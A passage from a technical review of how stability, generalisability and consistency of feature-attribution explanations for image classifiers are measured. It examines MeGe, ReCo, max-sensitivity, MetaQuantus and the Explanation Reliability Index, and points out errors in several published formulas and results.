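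$$\delta_x^{(i,j)} = d\big(E(f_i, x),\; E(f_j, x)\big), \qquad x \in V_i,\; j \ne i$$

where $d$ is one minus the absolute value of the Spearman correlation. Fel and colleagues sort the distances into two sets. The set $S^{=}$ contains those for which both networks classified the image correctly, and these distances should be small. The set $S^{\neq}$ contains those for which exactly one network was right, and these should be large, because one explanation should not justify two contradictory answers. They discard an image if both networks were wrong, even if the two wrong answers contradict each other.

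The comparison also leaves out pairs in which both networks were trained on the image, since they might agree simply because both had fitted it closely.

Fel and colleagues call the procedure a relaxed version of algorithmic stability, and the relaxation is large. Any two of the five networks share three training folds, and each also trains on one fold that the other does not, so a quarter of each network's training data is different. On CIFAR-10 that is 12,000 images, whereas algorithmic stability considers a change of one image.

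The procedure also takes a lot of computation. For CIFAR-10, one of the explainers needs 1,000 altered copies of each image, so explaining all 60,000 images for five networks takes 300 million predictions.

### MeGe and ReCo

Mean generalisability, or MeGe, turns the average distance in $S^{=}$ into a score that rises as the attributions become more alike:

$$\text{MeGe} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{|S^{=}|}\sum_{\delta \in S^{=}} \delta\right)^{-1}$$

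A score of 1 means that all the attributions in each pair had a distance of zero.

Relative consistency, or ReCo, measures how well a single threshold $\gamma$ separates the two sets. Ideally, every distance in $S^{=}$ is at or below the threshold and every distance in $S^{\neq}$ is above it. With $S$ as the two sets combined, the published formulas are

$$\text{TPR}(\gamma) = \frac{|\{\delta \in S^{=} : \delta \le \gamma\}|}{|\{\delta \in S : \delta \le \gamma\}|}, \qquad \text{TNR}(\gamma) = \frac{|\{\delta \in S^{\neq} : \delta > \gamma\}|}{|\{\delta \in S : \delta > \gamma\}|}$$

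$$\text{ReCo} = \max_{\gamma \in S}\; \text{TPR}(\gamma) + \text{TNR}(\gamma) - 1$$

TPR is the true positive rate and TNR is the true negative rate. Fel and colleagues describe a ReCo of 1 as perfect consistency and a ReCo of 0 as complete inconsistency.

They decided against standard measures of the difference between two distributions, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, because these ignore which distribution has the larger values. An explainer could score well on such a measure even if its attributions were more alike when the predictions contradicted each other than when they agreed.

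### A three-fold example

Suppose there are three networks and three folds, with one image in each fold. Network 1 was trained without image A, network 2 without image B and network 3 without image C. Every prediction is correct except network 3's for image C.

| Image | Networks compared | Spearman correlation | Distance | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | $S^{=}$ |
| A | 1 and 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | $S^{=}$ |
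| B | 2 and 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | $S^{=}$ |
| B | 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | $S^{=}$ |
| C | 3 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $S^{\neq}$ |
| C | 3 and 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | $S^{\neq}$ |

The average distance in $S^{=}$ is 0.3, so MeGe is $1/1.3 = 0.77$.

For ReCo, the best threshold is 0.6. Five distances are at or below it, and four of these belong to $S^{=}$, so the published TPR is 0.8. The only distance above it belongs to $S^{\neq}$, so the TNR is 1 and ReCo is 0.80. The next-best threshold, 0.3, gives a ReCo of 0.67.

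The rule behind $S^{\neq}$ is debatable because two networks can rely on the same part of an image and reach different conclusions. If both rely on an animal's face, but one classifies the animal as a husky and the other as a wolf, faithful heatmaps would highlight the face in both cases. ReCo would penalise the explainer for this, although a heatmap cannot show that the two networks used different visual features in the same place.

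### Testing the measures on damaged networks

Fel and colleagues tested the measures on 175 networks and four datasets: 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, CIFAR-10, satellite images from EuroSAT and small greyscale pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The ImageNet networks were ResNet-50s and the others were ResNet-18s.

Some networks trained normally. For others, Fel and colleagues added random noise to 5%, 10% or 30% of the layers, or trained the network with 5%, 10% or 30% of the labels wrong. They reasoned that worse training should produce less general and less consistent explanations, so a good measure should fall. (Five networks for each of these seven conditions make 35 per dataset, or 140 for four datasets, which leaves 35 of the 175 unaccounted for.)

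The study tested a control that assigns random scores and seven explainers: gradient saliency, gradient-times-input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and RISE. RISE hides random parts of an image thousands of times and scores each pixel by the model's average output when that pixel is visible.

MeGe and ReCo fell for every explainer as the damage increased. Grad-CAM and RISE were among the most sensitive.

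Fidelity behaved differently. The measure they used hides a random 15% of the pixels by setting them to 0, and repeats this with other random selections. It then calculates the correlation between the total attribution of the hidden pixels and the drop in the class score:

$$\mu F = \operatorname{Corr}_{u}\Big(\sum_{i \in u} E(f,x)_i,\;\; f(x) - f(x_{[u \to 0]})\Big)$$

Here $u$ is the set of hidden pixels. This score, averaged over 10,000 test images, stayed much the same even for badly damaged ImageNet networks. Fel and colleagues conclude that fidelity is essential but not sufficient, because a faithful explanation may describe a network whose strategies are inconsistent.

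The results support that conclusion, but they don't show that MeGe and ReCo measure the quality of an explainer. If each of the five networks received its own random noise, the networks became less alike, and faithful explanations of them should also have become less alike. The measures therefore describe the networks and the explainer together. Fel's thesis makes this clearer by presenting the measures mainly as a way to find models with better explanations. Fel and colleagues say that passing this test is necessary for a measure of generalisability or consistency, but not sufficient.

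### Choosing an explainer

Fel and colleagues suggest first picking the explainers with high fidelity and then using MeGe and ReCo to choose among them. The table shows four of the seven explainers on the undamaged ImageNet networks.

| Explainer | Fidelity | MeGe | ReCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

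RISE and Grad-CAM had the best fidelity, but RISE did much better on the other two measures, so Fel and colleagues prefer it here. They note that the ranking changes with the network and dataset. Based on all their experiments, they recommend RISE, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++.

Some of RISE's advantage may come from how the tests work. RISE and the fidelity measure both hide pixels by setting them to 0, and according to Fel's thesis, fidelity measures may favour explainers that use the same replacement value. RISE's maps also contain some noise because its random masks leave some pixels visible more often than others. If both networks received the same 4,000 masked copies of an image, their maps would share that noise, which would raise MeGe.

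Gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients multiply by the input, and Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this gives them artificially high MeGe scores because the image itself can dominate the explanation. For example, a black pixel has the value 0, so gradient-times-input gives it an attribution of 0 for every network.

This effect can be very large. Their version of gradient-times-input uses the absolute value of the gradient, so no score is negative and black pixels, which score zero, tie for last place. If half of an image is black and two networks rank the other pixels in unrelated orders, these ties alone produce a Spearman correlation of about 0.86 and a MeGe of 0.88. On Fashion-MNIST, where the clothes appear on a black background, both explainers had a published MeGe of 0.90, compared with 0.30 for gradient saliency.

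Multiplying by the input therefore turned one of the lowest scores into one of the highest, although the networks were the same.

### Networks with limited slopes

Fel and colleagues also looked for networks that are easier to explain. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output never changes by more than the input does, on CIFAR-10 and compared them with ResNet-18s. Both kinds were about 78% accurate.

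| Explainer | Fidelity, ResNet-18 | MeGe, ResNet-18 | ReCo, ResNet-18 | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| RISE | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

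ReCo rose for six of the seven explainers, and most for those that rely directly on the gradient with respect to the pixels. SmoothGrad's score went from one of the worst to the best, but the score for Grad-CAM++ fell by half. MeGe also improved for every explainer except Grad-CAM++. The Grad-CAM++ results contradict the abstract's claim that 1-Lipschitz networks give general and consistent explanations whatever the explanation method.

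The improvement is large, but the limit on the slope may not be the only cause. The 1-Lipschitz network has just three convolutional layers, far fewer than a ResNet-18. A small network may have fewer ways to solve the task, which could also make networks trained on different folds more alike. Training the same small network without the limit would separate the two explanations, but Fel and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

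They do not report fidelity for the 1-Lipschitz networks either. By their own selection rule, SmoothGrad's ReCo of 0.90 means little until someone has checked that its attributions are faithful to those networks.

### Does ReCo depend on predictive accuracy?

The published formulas for ReCo do not support Fel and colleagues' claim that its two rates let one assess explanations independently of the network's accuracy.

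A true positive rate normally divides by all the positive cases. Here that would be every distance in $S^{=}$. The published version divides by every distance at or below the threshold, which makes it a precision, the share of the distances classed as "small" that really belong to $S^{=}$. The published TNR has the same problem on the other side of the threshold. The standard rates would be

$$\text{TPR}(\gamma) = \frac{|\{\delta \in S^{=} : \delta \le \gamma\}|}{|S^{=}|}, \qquad \text{TNR}(\gamma) = \frac{|\{\delta \in S^{\neq} : \delta > \gamma\}|}{|S^{\neq}|}$$

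The difference matters because precision depends on the relative sizes of the two sets, and these depend on how often the networks are right.

Suppose each set has 100 distances and a fixed threshold puts 80 from each set on the correct side. Then 80 distances from $S^{=}$ and 20 from $S^{\neq}$ are below the threshold, so the precision there is 0.8. The precision above the threshold is also 0.8, so the score is $0.8 + 0.8 - 1 = 0.60$.

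If $S^{=}$ has 90 distances and $S^{\neq}$ has 10, then 72 from $S^{=}$ and 2 from $S^{\neq}$ fall below the threshold, a precision of 0.97. The other 18 from $S^{=}$ and 8 from $S^{\neq}$ fall above it, a precision of 0.31 for $S^{\neq}$. The score falls to 0.28, although 80% of each set is still on the correct side of the threshold. The standard rates give a score of 0.60 in both cases.

Assume that a network always classifies its own training images correctly. A distance then belongs to $S^{\neq}$ whenever the network that did not train on the image misclassifies it. If accuracy on unseen images is 90%, 10% of the distances belong to $S^{\neq}$. The next table shows the split, calculated in this way rather than measured, for other levels of accuracy, including those that Fel and colleagues report for three of their datasets.

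| Accuracy on unseen images | Score with the published rates | Score with the standard rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 78% (CIFAR-10) | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 88% (50 ImageNet classes) | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 95% (EuroSAT) | 0.16 | 0.60 |

ReCo uses the best threshold instead of a fixed one, which creates another problem for the published version. Suppose there are 900 distances in $S^{=}$ and 100 in $S^{\neq}$, and the explainer does not separate them at all. There is a 10% chance that the largest distance belongs to $S^{\neq}$. If it does, a threshold just below it gives a TNR of 1, because the only distance above the threshold is in $S^{\neq}$, and a TPR of $900/999$. ReCo is then at least 0.90. With the standard definitions of TPR and TNR, the same threshold gives 0.01.

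In the three-fold example, too, the published ReCo of 0.80 depends on the single distance above the threshold. With the standard rates, the threshold becomes 0.3 and ReCo is 0.75.

However, the experiments may not have used the published formulas. If the smallest distance belongs to $S^{=}$, as it usually would, then under those formulas a threshold at that distance gives a TPR of 1 and a TNR equal to the share of $S^{\neq}$ among the remaining distances. For networks that are 88% accurate, this share would probably be around a tenth, so ReCo should be at least about 0.1, but SmoothGrad's reported score on ImageNet was 0.02. The standard TPR and TNR can produce a score that low, which suggests that the mistake is in the formulas rather than the results.

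Later publications do not settle the matter. Fel's thesis repeats the formulas and the claim that they remove the effect of accuracy. The thesis refers readers to a software library, deel-ai's *Xplique*, for the code, but the library's overview lists both measures without formulas. Of the two measures, the library's documentation page on metrics, deel-ai's *API*, mentions only MeGe, with a note that its documentation is coming soon.

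Anyone using ReCo should therefore check which rates the software calculates. It would also help to report the sizes of $S^{=}$ and $S^{\neq}$ and to take an equal number of distances from each. Fel and colleagues describe a version that averages the score over all thresholds and say it gives similar results. Averaging greatly reduces the effect of a single extreme distance, but with the published rates the score would still depend on the set sizes.

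Even the standard rates only remove the effect of the sets' sizes. A more accurate network makes mistakes on fewer and probably harder images, so the content of $S^{\neq}$ changes as well as its size. If explanations of hard images vary more between networks, ReCo could change with accuracy even when the explainer works the same way. Fel and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing networks of similar accuracy, but that does not show whether ReCo is independent of accuracy. The tests on damaged networks cannot show this either, because the damage affected the networks and their explanations at the same time.

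### MeGe scores that should be impossible

The published MeGe scores do not match their formula either. The distance is one minus an absolute correlation, so its average cannot exceed 1 and MeGe cannot be lower than 0.5. But the reported ImageNet scores include 0.40 for gradient saliency, 0.36 for SmoothGrad and 0.34 for Grad-CAM.

Random attributions have correlations close to zero, so the formula would give the random control a MeGe of about 0.5. The three explainers would then have done worse than the control, but Fel and colleagues report that every explainer did better than it.

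Leaving out the absolute value would not explain the figures. The distance could then be as large as 2 and MeGe as low as 0.33, but a score of 0.36 would require an average correlation of -0.78. Networks that share most of their training images are very unlikely to rank pixels in nearly opposite orders.

The reported scores may be the average absolute correlation, which can fall to 0. The explainers would then still be in the right order, because both versions of the score fall as the average distance rises. If the experiments used a different distance, the order could change too.

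Even when used correctly, the formula counts a ranking and its reverse as identical. Suppose one network treats long ears as the strongest evidence for "rabbit" and a short tail as the strongest evidence against it, while another does the opposite and reaches the opposite conclusion. Their explanations contradict each other as much as their predictions do, as consistency requires, but ReCo would count them as the same. The problem mainly affects explainers that give both positive and negative scores, such as Integrated Gradients.

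Fel and colleagues' two checks on the distance could not have revealed this because neither included a reversed map. In one, they moved a bright spot across a small image in 100 steps and confirmed that the distance from the original grew. In the other, they added increasing noise. All six candidate distances passed both.

### Separating the missing example from everything else

A low MeGe can have causes other than leaving the image out of training. The two networks also differ in the rest of their training data, and they may have had different training seeds. Bogaert and colleagues found that changing the seed can alter explanations considerably even when the data are identical. Fel and colleagues do not report a control in which networks are retrained on the same folds with a new seed. If the explanations differed just as much in that control, the missing data would have had no measurable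 effect.

Random sampling in the explainer also adds to the distance between explanations. Fel and colleagues used 60 noisy copies per image for SmoothGrad, but Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues found that it needed about 200 for its explanations to stabilise, even on small networks. Part of SmoothGrad's low MeGe may therefore come from sampling rather than training.

The five-fold procedure already provides most of what a better comparison needs. If an image is in fold 1, networks 2 and 3 both trained on it, while network 1 did not. Networks 1 and 2 share three of their four training folds, as do networks 2 and 3, so the two comparisons differ only in that network 1 never saw the image. Fel and colleagues reasonably leave pairs like 2 and 3 out of their scores, because networks that both trained on the image might agree trivially, but that agreement would be a useful baseline.

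In the three-fold example, network 1's explanation of image A differs from the other two by an average of 0.2. If the explanations from networks 2 and 3 also differ from each other by 0.2, leaving out image A made no difference to its explanation. If they differ by only 0.05, the explanation depended heavily on whether the network had trained on the image. This comparison needs no further training or attributions, because the procedure already explains every image for every network.

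## Checking whether the measures work

Fel and colleagues checked MeGe and ReCo by damaging networks and confirming that the scores fell. Measures of stability need a similar check, called meta-evaluation. Meta-evaluation is difficult because nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary neural network's prediction, so nobody knows how stable that explanation should be.

### Perfect and random explanations

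Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, avoided this problem by using two cases where they knew what to expect. They tested max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution near an input, and average sensitivity, the mean change over the same nearby points. Researchers still use both, for example in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026).

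For the first case, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained a decision tree on 50,000 synthetic images of squares, crosses and circles to predict a number calculated from the count of each shape. A decision tree tests one pixel at a time, so the pixels on the path to a prediction give an exact explanation. They expected these explanations to have a sensitivity of 0. For the second case, they used random numbers as both explanations and predictions, and expected a sensitivity of 1.

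Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity were both 0.000 for the tree. For the random explanations, they were 0.011 and 0.010 respectively. The researchers concluded that both measures are unreliable, because random explanations appeared almost perfectly stable.

However, neither measure has an upper limit of 1. The random scores came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so two independent explanations with $n$ scores each should be about $\sqrt{2n}$ apart. For 10,000 scores, that distance is about 141, so the published formula should have given a very large number.

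A difference in units could explain the result. Some versions of max-sensitivity divide the change by the length of the input vector. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and are typically about 128, the length of a vector of $n$ values is about $128\sqrt{n}$, and random explanations score $\sqrt{2}/128 = 0.011$, which matches the published figure. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do not mention this division, but if their software performed it, 0.011 is the score of completely unstable explanations.

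The division would also make the tree's result uninformative, because with 10,000 pixel values the tree's attribution could move by a distance of 5 and the score would still round to 0.000. The correct score was also probably not exactly 0. The tree had 64,337 nodes, so it had more than 32,000 possible paths, and a correct explanation changes whenever a disturbance moves the input onto a different path.

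Both measures gave the random explanations a higher sensitivity than the tree's explanations. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a raw sensitivity score means little without a reference value than that these measures can't detect random explanations.

### MetaQuantus

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, use their software, MetaQuantus, to test whether a measure is reliable. MetaQuantus slightly disturbs the image or the network's weights without changing the predicted class, and then disturbs them enough to change it. A reliable measure's scores should stay similar after the minor disturbance and get worse after the major one. They do not try to establish whether the measure is valid, meaning that it measures what it is meant to.

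MetaQuantus averages four numbers between 0 and 1. Two use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired scores have shifted in one direction and gives a p-value near 0 when there is clear evidence of a shift. The other two are the share of explainers that keep their rank after a minor disturbance and the share of scores that get worse after a major one.

The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on 206 ImageNet images, averaged over disturbances to the image and to the network. The last row is a control that always returns the same scores.

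| Measure | Minor: no shift (p-value) | Major: shift (1 − p-value) | Minor: same ranking | Major: worse scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-sensitivity | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Constant control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Across four image datasets, Hedström and colleagues found that robustness measures such as these two were among the most reliable of the five categories they tested. But their average score of 0.61 is only slightly above the 0.50 for a control that ignores the explanation.

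The top of the scale is also hard to reach. If a minor disturbance moves scores up and down at random, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. This is true whether the changes are tiny or huge, because the test checks for a shift in one direction. The first column is therefore a poor measure of how much the scores changed.

Max-sensitivity has a more serious weakness that the average doesn't show. For one of the two types of disturbance, its scores clearly shifted after a major disturbance, but only 2.3% of them got worse, so the explanations nearly always appeared more stable. They may really have been more stable, since a broken network can respond less to its input, but this means that a good max-sensitivity score doesn't indicate that the network works.

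Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable measure is not necessarily valid. Comparing a new measure with existing ones, another common check, has the same limitation. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares LINV, a measure of noise in attribution maps, with existing stability measures and reports rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.93. LINV's correlation with other kinds of measure was at most 0.66. These results are good evidence that LINV measures much the same thing as the older stability measures, but LINV would also share any flaw they have in common.

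### Three chest X-ray models and two explainers

Even a valid measure could give a misleading result about a model if the result depends on the attribution method. In their ICML position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that researchers should not call a model's explanations stable without naming the method.

They trained three convolutional networks (DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3) to sort chest X-rays into five classes, including pneumonia, tuberculosis and COVID-19. They started from ImageNet weights, trained only the final layer for the first ten epochs (passes through the training data), and then trained the whole network. All three networks reached an AUC above 0.99.

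Elangovan and Ting compared each network's heatmaps at epoch 8 and epoch 19, so their "stability" is how little the heatmaps change with further training, rather than with changes in the input. They kept only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs, and measured overlap as the shared bright area divided by the total bright area. Both explainers are variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM gives each cell of a feature map its own weight, and Grad-CAM++ uses higher-order derivatives to set the weights.

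| Overlap between epochs 8 and 19 | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 swap places between LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, but ResNet50V2 is last under both, so Elangovan and Ting exaggerate when they call this a "complete architectural reversal". InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM also depends on how the images are weighted. The averages give rare diseases more weight, so tuberculosis accounts for 53% of the result with only 4% of the test images. When every image counts equally, InceptionV3 leads by only 0.019, which Elangovan and Ting class as a negligible effect. DenseNet201's lead under Grad-CAM++ is much larger, at 0.127.

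Within individual classes, the leading model changes with the explainer only for pneumonia. With both explainers, DenseNet201 leads for healthy lungs and COVID-19, and InceptionV3 leads for tuberculosis and lung opacity. InceptionV3's overlap is lower with Grad-CAM++ in every class and falls most for COVID-19, from 0.720 to 0.404. However, the smaller falls for tuberculosis and healthy lungs each lower its average more, because those classes have more weight.

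It is also unclear whether high overlap is desirable here. At epoch 8, most of each network still had its ImageNet weights, and the later training was meant to adapt them to X-rays. A network that learned better medical features should have different heatmaps afterwards.

Elangovan and Ting want papers to test at least two attribution methods, and regulators to require manufacturers to name the method they use. They also propose that benchmarks subtract the variance between methods from a model's average stability. This penalty is tiny because the variance is a squared difference. Applied to the table above with equal weights, their formula gives InceptionV3 0.705 and DenseNet201 0.694. They report 0.675 and 0.736, which reverses the order, apparently because they switched to averages that weight every image equally.

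### Does stability depend on the model or the method?

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar reached a seemingly different conclusion, that stability depends mainly on the attribution method. Their Feature Attribution Stability Suite compares attributions before and after changes to the image. The scores for Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients differed by 0.21 on average, while changing the network moved a single method's score by at most 0.09. Some of their published averages are inconsistent, but the more reliable results for rotation and noise also show a gap of about 0.2 or more between the two methods.

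The two claims are compatible, because one explainer can be more stable than another on every network even if the networks' order differs between explainers. In Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's own ImageNet results, for example, the transformer ViT-B/16 scored highest with Integrated Gradients, but ConvNeXt-Tiny scored highest with Grad-CAM.

The studies disagree more about how much the model matters. A simple way to see this is to write each stability score as

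$$S_{m,a} = \mu + \text{model}_m + \text{method}_a + \text{pair}_{m,a}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and the last term is whatever the separate effects of the model and method leave unexplained. In Elangovan and Ting's table, differences between models account for 82% of the variation, differences between methods for 13%, and the pair term for only 5%. Their title says that stability is not a property of the model, but in their own data the choice of model matters most.

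These percentages are rough because they come from six averages and one training run per network. The studies' different designs could also explain the disagreement. Elangovan and Ting changed the model and used two closely related explainers, while Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar changed the image and used four very different ones. The choice of explainer could therefore have a larger effect in the second study.

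An experiment to settle the question would test every explainer on every network with the same images and similarity measure, and would include both changes to the image and further training. It would need explainers from several families and at least five training runs of each architecture, because researchers cannot separate the effect of an architecture from that of its training seed with a single run. They could then calculate the three shares separately for each kind of change.

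They would also need to correct for the coarseness of Grad-CAM's maps by comparing each score with the same explainer's average score for pairs of different images.

### The Explanation Reliability Index

Instead of separating the causes of instability, a researcher can combine several kinds into one number. Sengupta and colleagues do this in their Explanation Reliability Index (ERI), published in February 2026. It rests on four requirements, which they call axioms:

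1. Small disturbances to the input should cause only small changes in the explanation.
2. When two features carry nearly the same information, merging them should not change the explanation.
3. Explanations should change smoothly as the model changes.
4. Explanations should remain similar when the data shift slightly or over time.

The formal axioms are weaker than their descriptions in this list. The first and fourth assume that the explainer is Lipschitz continuous, which already implies the limit on change that they require. The third describes the index itself, which must fall as explanations change more and equal 1 when they do not change at all.

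Each component of the index has the form $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the drift, a distance between explanations. With $d$ as the chosen distance, the five kinds of drift are:

| Component | What changes | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| ERI-S | The input, by random noise $\delta$ | Mean of $d(E(x), E(x+\delta))$ |
| ERI-R | Two redundant features become one | Mean of $d(E^{col}(x), E(x^{col}))$ |
| ERI-M | The model, between training stages or seeds | $d(E_t(x), E_{t'}(x))$ |
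| ERI-D | The data, from distribution $P$ to $P'$ | $d(\bar{E}_P, \bar{E}_{P'})$ |
| ERI-T | Time, from one step of a sequence to the next | Mean of $d(E(x_t), E(x_{t+1}))$ |

In the second row, $x^{col}$ is the input after merging, and $E^{col}(x)$ is the original explanation with the second feature's score deleted. This deletion can penalise a correct explanation. Suppose a model uses two identical temperature readings, and each contributes 0.3 to a prediction. After merging, the remaining reading contributes 0.6. The formula compares 0.6 with 0.3 and gives a drift of 0.3, whereas adding the two original scores would give a drift of zero.

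ERI-D has a different weakness, because it compares average explanations. If a shift in the data raised a feature's score by 0.2 for half the people and lowered it by 0.2 for the rest, the average would stay the same and ERI-D would be 1.

Sengupta and colleagues tested the index on brain recordings, movement data from sensors, Norwegian electricity demand and CIFAR-10 images. They cite the extreme instability of random attributions as evidence that the index detects unreliable explanations. Random attributions were indeed less stable under input noise, with a drift of 6 to 33, compared with about 1 for Integrated Gradients. Over time, however, random attributions had the lower drift on all three datasets in the main results. On the electricity data, their drift was 0.0061, compared with 0.9486 for Integrated Gradients, which would give ERI-T scores of 0.99 and 0.51.

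Other entries are hard to interpret. One drift value is negative, which is impossible for a distance. MCIR, a method designed to handle related features, has a drift of exactly zero everywhere. According to a note, this is true by construction, so it is not a test result.

The rankings of explainers stayed similar when the distance measure changed, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.92. The index was also used to choose between versions of a model from different stages of training. Choosing by the index gave the same version as choosing by lowest prediction error, so this example does not show that the index adds anything.

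Sengupta and colleagues show that a constant explanation gets a perfect ERI-T score even when it is not useful for prediction. They used each explainer's top features to predict an outcome and measured $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variation that those features accounted for. A constant explainer had an ERI-T of 1 and an $R^2$ of about 0, while gradient-times-input had an ERI-T of 0.21 and an $R^2$ of 0.87. They therefore recommend combining the index with a test of usefulness.

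The optional single ERI score merges the components and loses information that users need. Suppose one explainer scores 1.0 for input noise and 0.4 for model changes (ERI-M), and another scores 0.7 for both. A simple average is 0.7 in each case. A bank that never retrains its model should prefer the first explainer. A developer comparing two versions of a model may also prefer it, because a low ERI-M can mean that the explainer reveals real differences between them, whereas a single index treats every change in an explanation as a fault.

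The average also depends on arbitrary choices of scale. Stronger input noise lowers ERI-S but not ERI-M, so it changes how much each component contributes to differences between explainers. A drift of 0.25 gives a score of 0.8, but multiplying every attribution by ten lowers that score to 0.29.

### Comparing scores across papers

Several free toolkits calculate stability scores. Hedström and colleagues used Quantus, which offers more than 35 measures of explanation quality. OpenXAI covers tabular data, and LATEC is a benchmark of 17 attribution methods and 20 measures. With these toolkits, researchers don't have to write their own code and can more easily repeat an experiment exactly.

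The three toolkits do not yet make scores from different papers comparable. According to Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, all three test stability mainly with small random noise, and none removes cases in which the noise changed the predicted class. Their comparison table nevertheless credits Quantus with this filter, because Quantus assumes that predictions stay roughly the same. Two papers could therefore use the same toolkit and measure, but one could include far more changed predictions than the other.

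The same name can also refer to different formulas. Yeh and colleagues' max-sensitivity is a plain distance, but the version that Hedström and colleagues ran in Quantus divides it by the length of the input. "Stability" can also describe the model's prediction instead of a comparison between two attributions. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025), an explanation is a set of selected features, and it is "hard stable" at radius $r$ if revealing up to $r$ more features never changes the model's prediction. Its "soft stability" is the share of such additions that leave the prediction unchanged.

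A measure's result also depends on the number of random samples (10 in Hedström and colleagues' tests), the size of the noise, the scaling of the attributions and the choice of distance measure.

Readers can compare explainers within one paper if all were tested with the same model, inputs and settings. Scores from different papers can be compared safely only if all of these match, including the software version, and papers rarely report enough detail to check.

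Reference values would help more than another measure. Alongside each score, researchers could report the scores that the same code gives for random attributions and for attributions of two unrelated inputs. For example, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' score for random attributions was 0.011, which looks excellent on its own. If an explainer in another paper scored 0.010 with the same code and images, readers who had that reference value would know that the explainer was almost as unstable as random numbers.

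## Whether these properties can be tested separately from accuracy

Random attributions give a reference value for the unstable end of the scale, and an explainer that returns the same map for every input and every model gives one for the stable end. This explainer's local Lipschitz constant and max-sensitivity are 0, and its maps agree perfectly across reruns, retrained models and architectures. If the map marks the centre of every picture, MeGe is 1. Of the six properties that researchers measure by varying the input, seed, model or training data, it scores badly only on consistency. The distances between its maps are all 0 whether or not the two networks contradict each other, so ReCo with the standard rates is 0.

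Arun and colleagues used something similar to this explainer, an average picture, as their lower baseline for localisation. It would have had perfect repeatability and reproducibility, and only XRAI located disease significantly better. Randomising the network's weights would have immediately revealed the problem, because the picture would not have changed.

### Faithfulness as a companion measure

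Yeh and colleagues object to their own max-sensitivity measure on the grounds of the constant explainer, which gives every input the same explanation. They conclude that sensitivity is only a partial measure of an explanation, and that anyone who lowers it should use faithfulness to check how far to lower it.

Others reply that stability remains a separate requirement for some uses. Subhash and colleagues note that users often assume an explanation also applies to inputs they see as similar, and may act wrongly if it does not. A faithfulness score for a single input can't detect this problem. For example, the gradient of $\max(0, x)$ is exactly right at $x = 0.001$ but would mislead someone who applied it at $x = -0.001$.

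An explanation that is faithful across a neighbourhood of inputs arguably meets the needs of people who want to predict what the model will do. It doesn't address the case of two nearly identical loan applicants who compare their letters and find different reasons, each of them accurate. The lender may owe them similar reasons even if neither will use the letter to predict anything.

### When instability implies unfaithfulness

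Yeh and colleagues measure faithfulness by treating the attribution as a forecast. If a random change $I$ is subtracted from the input, for instance to set some features to zero, the attribution predicts that the output will drop by $I^\top E(f,x)$. Infidelity is the average squared error of that forecast:

$$\text{INFD}(E, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^\top E(f,x) - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

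They then link infidelity to stability. Let $A$ be the most that the forecast drop can change when the input moves by up to $r$. Let $B$ be the most that the model's output can change over the same distance, and $B'$ the same quantity after subtracting $I$, with all three averaged over $I$. Somewhere within $r$ of the input, infidelity must be at least

$$\left(\frac{A - B - B'}{2}\right)^2$$

For example, if the forecast can change by 1 while the model's output changes by at most 0.1 in each case, infidelity reaches at least 0.16 somewhere nearby, which is a typical error of 0.4. This happens because the forecasts vary too much to all be close to the true values, which are nearly constant.

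The published theorem omits a condition its proof needs, that $A$ is larger than $B + B'$. Without this condition, the theorem can fail for a linear model. The gradient predicts every drop exactly and $A$ is 0, but squaring the negative difference $A - (B + B')$ gives a positive minimum error. With the condition added, the bound implies that an attribution that changes much more than the model does must be unfaithful somewhere nearby, but a steady attribution may or may not be faithful.

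### Why studies disagree about a trade-off

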